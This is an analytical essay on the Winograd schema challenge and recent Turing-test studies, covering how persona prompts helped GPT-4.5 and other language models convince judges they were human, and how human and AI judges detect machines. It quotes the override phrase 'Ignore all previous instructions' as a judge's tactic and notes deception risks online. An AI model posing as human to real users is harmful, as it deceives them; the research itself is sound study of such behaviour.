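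The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the organisers began with 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books. In one from *Little Women*, Mrs March gives a mother some gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The reader must infer that "she" is Mrs March, because nobody would say this of the baby's actual mother. Six programs entered and the best scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for examples the organisers had already published, and did no better than chance on the new ones. No program qualified to try the schemas themselves.

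Three years later, programs could solve most of the schemas by using language models, which estimate how probable a piece of text is. To answer the question about the trophy, such a program can replace "it" with each noun in turn and choose the version the model rates as more probable. Researchers then improved the models by training them further on similar problems. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In November another group reached 90.1%, close to the human score of about 95%. That group had also collected about 44,000 similar new problems from paid members of the public.

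Critics had predicted this. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and machines, warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could do it.

Later studies found several weaknesses in the test. Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs far more often than of trees. This can't be the main explanation for the models' scores, because a program that solved all 37 this way and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Elazar and colleagues added that the scoring was lax, that other unintended clues remained, and that models might have learned answers or relevant knowledge from their training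 data. When they corrected for such problems, the models' scores dropped significantly. But these models had extra training on the task, so the result doesn't settle how well later models do without it.

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) concludes that programs could exploit weaknesses in the Winograd schema challenge without human-level intelligence, as they could with the Turing test. Kocijan and colleagues think their own challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. Even a perfect score would have covered only the subjects in the set, which hardly touched on ethics, crafts or farming.

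In 2022 they also saw little evidence that language models could consistently reason with common sense. That judgement applies to the models of the time, but the criticism of the test doesn't depend on it, because a model with plenty of common sense may solve the schemas without using it and get the same score as if it had.

The fixed format prevented evasion, but it also meant programmers knew exactly what to prepare for. As early as 2013, Charles Ortiz and others had suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark an explanation. Later models that chose the right noun often could not choose the right reason for it. Kocijan and colleagues now recommend accepting tests that are harder to mark, such as asking for free answers about a long document or questioning a system interactively to see how deep its understanding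 goes. Interactive questioning would need someone able to think of the next question.

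## Large language models tested for two minutes, five, fifteen and without limit

In 2023 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, turned the two-party test into an online game. Each player had two minutes to decide whether the other party was human or a machine. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, report that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month, and that they correctly identified 73% of the people they met and 60% of the machines. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a smaller experiment with better controls, in which each judge had five minutes with one hidden party. About 100 judges met each kind of party, and they judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

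The two-minute game allowed only four or five messages from each side, with at most 100 characters in each. AI21 Labs gave its machines characters suited to such a short chat, including Henry, a 41-year-old vet from Honolulu who was bad at maths and rudely told anyone with a factual question to try Google. Some human players pretended to be machines, and variants of "As an AI language model" became one of the most common phrases in their messages. When a machine wrote something senseless, players often concluded that a person was imitating a bot. The players' 60% is therefore weak evidence of how well people could spot a machine next to someone trying to seem human.

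Jones and Bergen's human witnesses tried to convince the judge that they were human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because, unlike ELIZA's, it did not differ significantly from 50%. But 50% is a poor standard for a two-party test, because judges can call everyone human. These judges called real people human 13 percentage points more often than GPT-4, a statistically significant difference, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The published version of the paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added games in which students judged a newer model, GPT-4o, with the same prompt. The students called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people 71%. By comparison with the people in the same experiment, GPT-4o passed and GPT-4 fell short.

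### Three parties and five minutes

Jones and Bergen then held three-party tests, releasing the results in 2025 and publishing them in the journal PNAS in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. A round went as follows:

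1. The software paired two participants, one as judge and one as human witness, and added a machine.
2. The judge saw two conversations side by side and wrote first in each. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and each party could send only one at a time.
3. After five minutes, or sooner if the judge was ready, the judge picked the human, rated his or her own confidence and gave a reason.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played both with and without a persona prompt. Over 1,023 games, the machines had these win rates:

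| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

LLaMa's overall result is open to Hayes and Ford's complaint that a pass is only a failure to find a difference, and so is GPT-4.5's result without a persona on Prolific, where it won 32 of 76 games (42%). That isn't significantly below 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 53%, and a larger experiment might well have found a difference. If a machine passes whenever its score is not significantly below 50%, small experiments are easier to pass than large ones.

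Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person significantly more often than chance, which can't be explained by too few games or by judges who didn't try. The result also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person, since reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. Judges noticed some difference between the two but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

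Jones and Bergen consider whether a machine that does better than people has failed the test. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so one real person might regularly beat another. They suggest that judges compare each party with their ideas of a person and of an AI, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did. That seems right, but it makes the result depend on what judges in 2025 expected. People who had since learned that a machine can write in lower case and use slang might judge the same transcripts differently.

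The judges also had little evidence to judge from. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each party. The judges whom Eugene Goostman fooled in 2014 had each sent it almost six messages.

### What the persona prompt changed

Jones and Bergen told every language model in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included the human players' instructions, a description of the screen, some recent news and things the players would all know, such as how much the study paid or which psychology courses the university was offering. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts with seven models.

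Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%, though GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, and neither did GPT-4o. These win rates are therefore a poor measure of intelligence, since by that standard GPT-4o would be no more intelligent than ELIZA, a 1960s program that rephrased the user's sentences.

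In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) compare the prompts with Eugene Goostman's role as a Ukrainian boy. The prompt in the earlier two-party test described GPT-4 as young, "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and bad at maths, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that judges made allowances for it as they had for Eugene.

The two personas are similar, but they mostly hide opposite things. Eugene could not say how many legs a camel has, and its persona excused that ignorance. A language model can answer most such questions, along with hundreds that no ordinary person could, so its persona has to excuse it for not answering them. Turing foresaw this when he expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In the three-party games, one of the judges' reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that the real person didn't know something,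 whereas a judge in 1991 would have counted that kind of ignorance against a program.

Still, the persona probably also helps hide any weaknesses the model has, as Eugene's did, because a shy teenager who writes short, offhand messages gives the judge less to examine. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the gain came from hiding strengths and how much from hiding weaknesses.

Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona undermines the pass. They argue that every program follows somebody's instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a good answer to the complaint that the model had help.

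Their other argument, that superficial tricks of style could make a machine fail but could not by themselves make it succeed, is weaker. They reason that the machine must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But a direct comparison guards against such tricks only if judges look past them. If judges pick whichever party types more casually, the more casual typist wins, whatever its other abilities. The judges' explanations suggest that this happened fairly often. The largest class of reasons, 27%, concerned style, such as a typing error or wording that sounded more human, and many others amounted to a gut feeling.

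Without a persona, the models failed: they were told to pass for human and could write like a teenager, but they did not do so on their own. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen figured that out for them when they supplied the persona. A machine should have to choose its own persona before we credit it with the intelligence of a good impostor.

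### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the three-party games, such as asking about the other party's day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour. They asked outright whether a party was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or what was on the screen. Only 12% of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning, the category that would cover Turing's sample questions about a sum and a chess endgame.

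Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters or made-up words, or tried a jailbreak (a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges did either. The rules of the first Loebner contests would have forbidden both as trickery, and Joseph Weintraub had said that typing gibberish was the way to expose his own program.

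Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily describe being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they have read a great deal about it. Mitchell Kapor had expected such questions to defeat any machine that learned by reading.

These results don't prove that a particular question works, because judges chose their own questions, and someone who thinks of trying a jailbreak may be a better judge in other ways. The ranking of questions also changes between experiments. In the two-party test of 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. Jones and Bergen found a higher figure, 80%, for judges who accused the other party of being an AI, but those judges had probably already made up their minds.

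*Human or Not?* had enough games to measure small differences. Against an average of 60% correct when the other party was a machine, the players' success varied with what they talked about:

| What the player did | Right about the machine |
|---|---|
| Discussed wars and other international conflicts | 68% |
| Asked for something an AI usually refuses to do | 65% |
| Used rude or vulgar language | 64% |
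| Asked about opinions or personal relationships | About 60% |
| Discussed social media trends | 55% |
| Commented on spelling | 55% |

The players who commented on spelling probably took mistakes as a sign of a person, but AI21 Labs had told some of its machines to make spelling mistakes. The machines also received that day's local news and weather reports, so questions about current events were less useful for identifying them than players assumed. Jannai and colleagues think the conflicts may have been too complicated, or the supplied news may not have covered them well enough.

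Players sometimes caught a model contradicting its persona by switching languages. AI21 Labs had told its models to play people who understood only English, but a model would sometimes reply sensibly to a message in another language and still claim to know only English. A judge can't easily discover such a contradiction in a conversation about hobbies. The game made this tactic harder by accepting only the Latin alphabet and emojis, a restriction meant only to keep the chats in English.

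The judges in all these tests were allowed to ask anything, but most kept to the ordinary conversation of strangers, which the developers had prepared the models for. The same habit is a problem for Shieber's argument about random questions, though a language model can benefit from it without a stock of prepared answers.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit to test whether five minutes was too short for judges to get beyond small talk. Judges could not finish early. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona.

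GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above it. The judges again clearly recognised ELIZA, so a lack of effort or an insensitive test can't explain the other two models' win rates.

A typical conversation now had 22 messages, or about 11 replies from each party instead of four. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of giving a machine away, the machine would get through four replies undetected 66% of the time but through 11 only 31% of the time. LLaMa's pass rate did not fall that much, probably because someone who can chat about a weekend for four messages can usually do it for 11, and a judge who keeps to such subjects gets more of the same evidence.

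The longer games may have helped the judges a little. Only LLaMa and ELIZA played both lengths. With Prolific judges, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. GPT-5's 59% was also lower than GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific judges, but game length may not explain that gap, because these are different models and Jones and Bergen had selected the persona prompt before GPT-5 was in the experiment.

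Either drop alone could be luck. Their average is about ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 18 if we treat all the games as independent, so the judges in the longer games probably did better. The extra time is an obvious explanation but not the only one, because these judges were different people, tested months later, who each judged two games instead of four.

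Within each experiment, the length of a game was only weakly related to judges' accuracy. In the five-minute games, judges who took longer were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not significant. They did significantly better against LLaMa and significantly worse against ELIZA. In the 15-minute games, where only the number of messages could vary, that number had no detectable effect on accuracy.

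Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not account for their original result. This is fair for a limit of 15 minutes, because LLaMa still won at least as often as the people it played against. If the ten-point drop is real, the judges went from being wrong about two times in three to roughly the level of guessing, so they still could not tell which player was the machine.

### No time limit, and the man-and-woman game

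In an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges had as long as they wanted, and they identified the machine almost every time. Temtsin and colleagues, who include the Turing scholar Diane Proudfoot, ran the experiment and revised their report in August 2026. They wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone had before, and they set no time limit because Turing had given none. They also used the scoring rule that Copeland finds in Turing's paper, under which the computer must fool judges as often as a man posing as a woman does, so they held some games with a computer and others with a man posing as a woman.

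The judge sat in one room with two laptops, each connected to one hidden party, and the human witness sat in another. Everyone practised with the software first. After deciding, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other, then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to call the experimenter. Each participant played only once. After excluding games with technical faults or confused players, Temtsin and colleagues had 37 games of each kind, with 185 participants in all.

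The judges identified the computer, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. They identified the man in only 16 of 37, so the men fooled them 57% of the time and the machine 3%. GPT-4-Turbo failed by the standard of matching the men's rate, and it would also have failed by a standard of 50% or even the 30% in Turing's forecast.

The man-and-woman game gives a pass mark that comes from Turing's text, unlike 30% or 50%, but it made no practical difference in this experiment. The judges' 43% accuracy was not significantly different from guessing, and Temtsin and colleagues admit that they could not recommend one benchmark over another on the statistics alone. They prefer the man-and-woman game because it is closer to what Turing described.

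The men's success rate is also an imprecise benchmark unless it is measured over a great many games. With 37 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. GPT-5's 59% in the 15-minute test would pass comfortably if the true rate were near 41%, but clearly fail if it were near 72%. The benchmark depends on which men play, too. Some are much better than others at pretending to be a woman, so an organiser could make the machine's task easier by recruiting men who do it badly.

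Judges took an average of 14 minutes (median 12) to decide about the computer and 24 minutes to decide about the man. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other experimenters found that models passed. They argue that time pressure can lead people to ask simpler questions, and that a machine can use up a fixed period by writing long replies. They advise planning at least 44 minutes per game, the average for the man-and-woman game plus two standard deviations of about ten minutes each. About 23 minutes would have been enough for 90% of the computer games.

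But the judges may have taken longer than they needed. A judge who suspects a machine after three minutes may carry on for another ten to make sure, especially with no time limit. Temtsin and colleagues did not record what the judges thought during the conversation, so we don't know how many of the 36 would already have been right after five minutes.

Their own analysis also found that the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the judge was right. This is not much evidence that time is unimportant either, because the judges gave only one wrong verdict in all the computer games. The judges also chose when to stop, and they probably took longer over difficult cases, which could hide any benefit of extra time.

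### Why these tests do not isolate time

Time is only one of many things that differ between the San Diego experiments and the New Zealand one:

| | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a persona or character | GPT-4.5, LLaMa | GPT-5, LLaMa | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character | Introverted young person who uses slang | The same | Student who writes formally but makes mistakes |
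| Setting | Online | Online | Two rooms at a university |
| Judges | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Prolific workers | Members of the university, after practice |
| Games per judge | Four | Two | One |
| Typical length | 4.2 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Games the machine won | 73% and 56% | 59% and 56% | 3% |

The time limit cannot be the main explanation, as the row for length shows. Judges in the 15-minute experiment spent slightly longer on each game than most of the New Zealand judges did, yet the machines fooled them more than half the time.

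The difference in models is a more likely reason. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it over the standard GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They think their result might extend to other language models because, in their view, progress has become incremental. GPT-5's result makes that hard to believe, and by August 2026 GPT-4-Turbo was more than two years old.

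The prompt was probably worse, too. Its instructions were to pose as a student at the university, answer in formal language using no more than two sentences, keep strictly to the question, and make frequent grammatical mistakes. Formal English full of errors is an odd way for a student to chat. The model was also supposed to wait before answering, as a person would, but a language model can't do this by itself. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

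Temtsin and colleagues checked that the model could keep pretending to be human for ten questions, whereas Jones and Bergen had picked the best of several models and prompts. Since a persona alone could raise GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, one model's failure with one prompt is little evidence of how it would do with a better one. The New Zealand result still refutes any claim that language models pass regardless of how they are set up.

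The setting may have mattered as well. A student playing one game in a laboratory, with an experimenter watching over a video link, is likely to take it more seriously than a paid worker at home who has several to get through. Temtsin and colleagues rightly point out that nobody can control what happens around an online judge. The setting and the unlimited time could each account for part of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's 3% and GPT-4o's 21% in San Diego without a persona.

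Two smaller tests help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the time limit. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier three-party experiment in which judges had only seven minutes and still identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish judges had no time limit, but did no better than guessing against the much later ChatGPT 5.2. The results follow the model and its instructions more closely than the time allowed, though neither test was large and the Finnish researchers gave their model some help.

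To measure the effect of time, an experimenter would have to use one model with one prompt, draw all the judges from the same group, and randomly assign them to games of, say, five, 15 and 45 minutes. A cheaper design would hold only long games and ask each judge for a provisional verdict every few minutes, though giving one might change what the judge asks next. Either design would show whether judges keep learning after the fifth reply.

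### One minute on video, and the missing hour

Some developers have moved towards shorter tests. On 1 October 2026, the video-agent company Tavus announced that its model Griffin was the first to pass a real-time video Turing test. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, 48% of the people who had a one-minute video call with the model thought they had talked to a real person, while no earlier system had exceeded 2%. Tavus says the participants did not know what they were talking to.

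The jump from 2% to 48% is a considerable technical achievement, since Griffin has to produce a convincing face, voice and sense of timing together. It is weaker evidence about thinking than the text experiments, because the looks and voice that Turing wanted to leave out may largely decide the verdict on a video call, and one minute leaves time for only a greeting and perhaps two or three questions. This was also a two-party test, so the 48% needs a comparison with real callers. Griffin would still be fairly easy to tell from a real person if people on a one-minute call recognised real callers as human 95% of the time, but it would nearly match them if that figure were only 55%.

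Longer tests of current models are harder to find. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues for longer conversations, but its own two-chat experiment took participants about nine minutes on average, including a survey. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work, and suggest these would also show how well a model could keep up a deception for that long. Nobody appears to have published a test that long with a model released in 2026. The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor requires two hours with each hidden party, whereas the longest games in San Diego gave the judge 15 minutes in total for both.

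## How much the choice of judges changes the result

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) tested how much the judge matters by having different judges assess the same conversations. In 616 two-party games, students questioned a person, ELIZA or GPT-4o for up to five minutes. Fifty more people from the same student population then read and judged 50 transcripts each. GPT-4o also judged the transcripts.

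| Judge | Right overall | Right about people | Right about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Students who read the transcripts | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 25% |

The overall figures understate how well GPT-4o judged. The hidden party was a machine in 395 of the 616 games, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the live judges. Averaging the last two columns instead gives the live judges 65.5%, the readers 63% and GPT-4o 58.5%. GPT-4o could tell people from machines to some extent, but it called 81% of the hidden parties human.

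The live judges' small lead over the readers was not statistically significant. The lead was 16 percentage points in an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), but the readers and live judges in that version came from different populations and may have had different ideas about how machines write.

Comparing the readers with the live judges measures only what a judge gains by choosing the questions personally, because the readers could see everything the live judges had asked. That gain is small if another student would have asked roughly the same things, so the result doesn't show that the questions hardly matter. Colby's computer scientists were worse off, because they read interviews by psychiatrists who weren't looking for a machine. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the live judges may not have known which questions would be revealing,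 or that GPT-4o may have been able to answer them convincingly.

Asking further questions also did little to improve the accuracy of the Finnish judges in Segersven and Henttonen's test. They made 178 assessments during their games and left 24% undecided. When they did decide, they were right 49% of the time. They left far fewer of their final verdicts undecided, but were still right only about half the time.

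### Six narrow tasks

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared judges on a much larger scale. Their paper, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour on 26 October, covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of the tests the judge saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the tests "Turing-like". An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results for the human judges:

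| Task | What the person or machine did | Right about people | Right about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Described a picture | 67% | 46% |
| Word association | Answered one word with another | 58% | 47% |
| Conversation | Chatted, usually for 24 messages | 66% | 47% |
| Colour | Named the main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% |
| Objects | Named three things in a picture | 53% | 63% |
| Attention | Moved its gaze around a picture | 63% | 50% |

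The two columns average between 52% and 58% for every task, so the human judges did only a little better than guessing. In the conversations, judges averaged 60% when the topic was technology and 53% when it was music.

Most of the AI judges were simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples. On captions, the classifier correctly identified 72% of the people and 83% of the machines without seeing the pictures. The classifiers also did far better than people on word association. In the conversation task, the classifier correctly identified 65% of the people and 67% of the machines, although it saw only one sentence at a time. The chatbot Blenderbot was the easiest model for the classifier to detect but the hardest for human judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge the conversation as a whole, while the classifier uses the statistics of a sentence.

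But the classifiers had far more practice than the people. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on only as many examples as human judges had received in a training session, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word association, and the two were about equal on conversation. The classifiers also did less well against models whose answers they had not trained on, falling slightly behind the human judges in the conversation task.

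Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test on a mobile app, in which the human judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. They were right even in the games that the app limited to a single exchange, so they can't have needed follow-up questions. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, and its replies differed from a person's in length and timing. When Zhang and colleagues tried a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, the judges began to make mistakes, but they made fewer in longer games. This is better evidence than the GPT-3.5 result that asking their own questions helps judges.

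### Why AI judges succeed in one study and fail in another

Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots acting as judges detected only three AI participants in 98 tests. The primary paper seems to be *When machines judge humanness*, a preprint that describes 238 tests with seven chatbots and the same three detections. The hidden party was probably an AI in 98 of those tests, in which case the judges detected about 3% of the AIs.

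These judges, which included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could ask up to ten questions of their own. They asked most often about feelings, memory and behaviour, and usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the personality or emotions seemed. Questions about human experience had not helped the human judges in San Diego much either. On average the chatbots rated AI participants 88% likely to be human and real people 78%, so they had noticed a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round.

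Zhang's classifiers had learned from labelled answers which features belonged to machines, whereas the seven chatbots had to rely on what they had already learned about people and machines. Labelled examples also helped when Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge conversations. It did poorly with no examples, but after seeing one, it correctly identified 59% of the people and 56% of the machines.

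The result also depends on the form of the verdict. Many chatbot judges, like GPT-4o in the San Diego study, call nearly everyone human if the rules allow it. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged spoken dialogues and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people, and several models labelled most of the dialogues as human. A judge who must choose which of two parties is human cannot label both as human.

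Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave AI judges that choice. They took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games and asked each judge which of the two hidden parties was the human. The original live judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%, while several smaller or older models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3.5 managed only 40%. A persona prompt still fooled the best of them fairly often:

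| Judge | Right when the machine had no persona | Right when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Live human judges | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The machines with a persona therefore won 60% of these games with human judges and would have won only 41% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The published percentages imply that 271 of the pairs involved a persona, enough to make 41% significantly lower than the 50% expected from guessing. So the same machines, with the same words, passed with the human judges but would have failed with Opus 4.6. However, Hager and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar text. These two judges might do worse against models of their own generation.

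GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, more often than any language model, and a persona made little difference to its accuracy. It works by measuring the probability a language model would assign to each word. It was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's sentences come from templates and don't have the statistics of a language model's text. The two language models identified ELIZA every time. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed using machines as judges to find out whether they understand minds as people do, but GPTZero's success shows that a judge can be very accurate without understanding minds at all.

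### Differences that judges miss

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, investigated Hayes and Ford's suspicion that judges may overlook the differences between a machine and a person. They collected short written answers to questions about stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. A judge saw one answer by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5, and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's. The experiments involved more than 3,800 people.

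To find out how much evidence the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Human judges did much worse. The next table gives their sensitivity, a measure on which 0 means guessing and a negative score means that the judge tends to pick the wrong answer:

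| Judge | Machine that wrote the answers | Told to find the machine | Told to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

So people found GPT-5 hard to recognise mainly because they overlooked differences. GPT-4 detected that one answer was longer, but when it had to find the human it chose the longer answer, which was usually the machine's. GPT-5 used the right cues and correctly matched them to the human or the machine.

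People also did better when told to look for the machine than when told to look for the human. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human. An organiser might be able to raise or lower a machine's score by rephrasing the question, but this effect was found with single written answers and may not appear in a live conversation.

### Experienced human judges

The strongest evidence for using experienced judges comes from a study of articles. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI-written articles very reliably. When five such people read 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They remained accurate even when a model had paraphrased the text or tried to make it sound more human.

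This probably only partly carries over to conversation. An article may give a judge hundreds of words to go on, while judges in the five-minute San Diego games had only a few short replies. A persona prompt can also make the model write in lower-case slang instead of the style that frequent users learn to recognise.

A majority vote improves accuracy only if most of the judges do better than guessing. Suppose five judges decide independently. If each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But the live judges in Hager's transcripts were right about machines with a persona only 40% of the time, and a majority of five such judges would be right 32% of the time. Adding judges makes the verdict less accurate when they share a mistaken idea of how machines talk.

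The direct evidence on whether experience makes people better judges is mixed. Rathi and colleagues found no sign that people who knew more about language models, or had more experience with them, were better at judging transcripts. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship in live games either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, frequent chatbot users did better in only one of the four comparisons, where they had to pick out GPT-5's answer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machines' answers in the language tasks than other judges did but were no better at recognising people's.

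These results contradict Russell's less than they might seem to. Most come from comparing people by how often they say they use a chatbot, a crude measure of skill. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without paying attention to its prose. Russell's readers used chatbots for writing, and an interest in prose may matter more than hours of use.

Training has not yet made judges much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, and these judges improved only slightly, which could be due to chance. Rathi's readers did not improve over their 50 transcripts, but nobody told them which verdicts were correct. People online also seldom find out when they have mistaken a machine for a person.

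Payment alone doesn't produce good judges either. The Prolific workers in San Diego were paid to take part, and the machines fooled them more often than they fooled the students. A more useful experiment would select judges with a record of correct verdicts, pay them for accuracy and let them ask their own questions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a current model.

### Lay judges or experts

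Turing wanted average judges who were not experts on machines. Critics have long thought such judges are too easy to fool, an objection Jones and Bergen trace to Gunderson in 1964. Passing with average judges means something different from passing with experts.

If lay judges can't pick out the machine, it meets ordinary people's expectations of how a person talks. This matters for deception online, where the victims will mostly be lay people. It is weaker evidence of intelligence, because the judges may never have asked questions that require it. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", which fairly describes a pass before lay judges.

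A pass before experts on machines is much better evidence that the machine converses as people do, since these judges know the usual giveaways and have looked for them. A failure may mean very little, because the giveaways may have nothing to do with intelligence. In Zhao's experiment, for example, dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors helped to identify GPT-5. Turing wanted to avoid expert judges of this kind, and GPTZero is the extreme case.

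Which judge is better therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. If Turing meant the game as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking, some unfair failures would be acceptable, but a single machine that passed without thinking would refute the condition. By this reasoning he should have wanted the most demanding judges available, and the critics' argument is stronger. The drawback is that experts may always find some trivial sign of a machine, and then the test will never tell us anything.

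Organisers could reduce this problem by hiding the trivial signs. Software could correct both parties' spelling and punctuation and release their replies after the same delay, just as Turing used typing to hide the voice. An expert would then have to rely on what the machine said. A machine would also lose part of the advantage it gets from a persona prompt that makes it type casually. Some irrelevant signs would remain, because style also shows in the choice of words.

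Another solution is to put the expertise into the questions. A contributor to the forum thread *Does the adversarial Turing test exist?* proposes using at least 30 educated judges with no special knowledge of AI, and having three to five other people secretly write new questions for each test. The judges would rate the quality of the answers as well as guess which came from a machine. Rathi's result gives this some support, since readers did nearly as well as the people who had asked the questions. But a fixed list rules out follow-up questions, and Rathi's live judges may have made poor use of them.

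Any judges' verdict will become outdated as people get used to chatbots and as the machines change. People who had never used a chatbot were ready to believe in ELIZA, but most students now identify it as a machine. In Zhao's experiments, length was the best clue that an answer came from GPT-4 but a much weaker clue for GPT-5, so a judge who had learned to distrust long answers would have had to learn a different clue.

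Organisers can measure some of this change by keeping their transcripts and giving them to new judges every few years. Hager and colleagues have in effect done this with AI judges, and machines that beat people in the original games lost to the newer judges. If human readers also became better at identifying the same machines, we would know that the judges had improved, because the conversations had not changed. But the new readers could not question the machines, so they might miss weaknesses that a live judge could by then have exposed.
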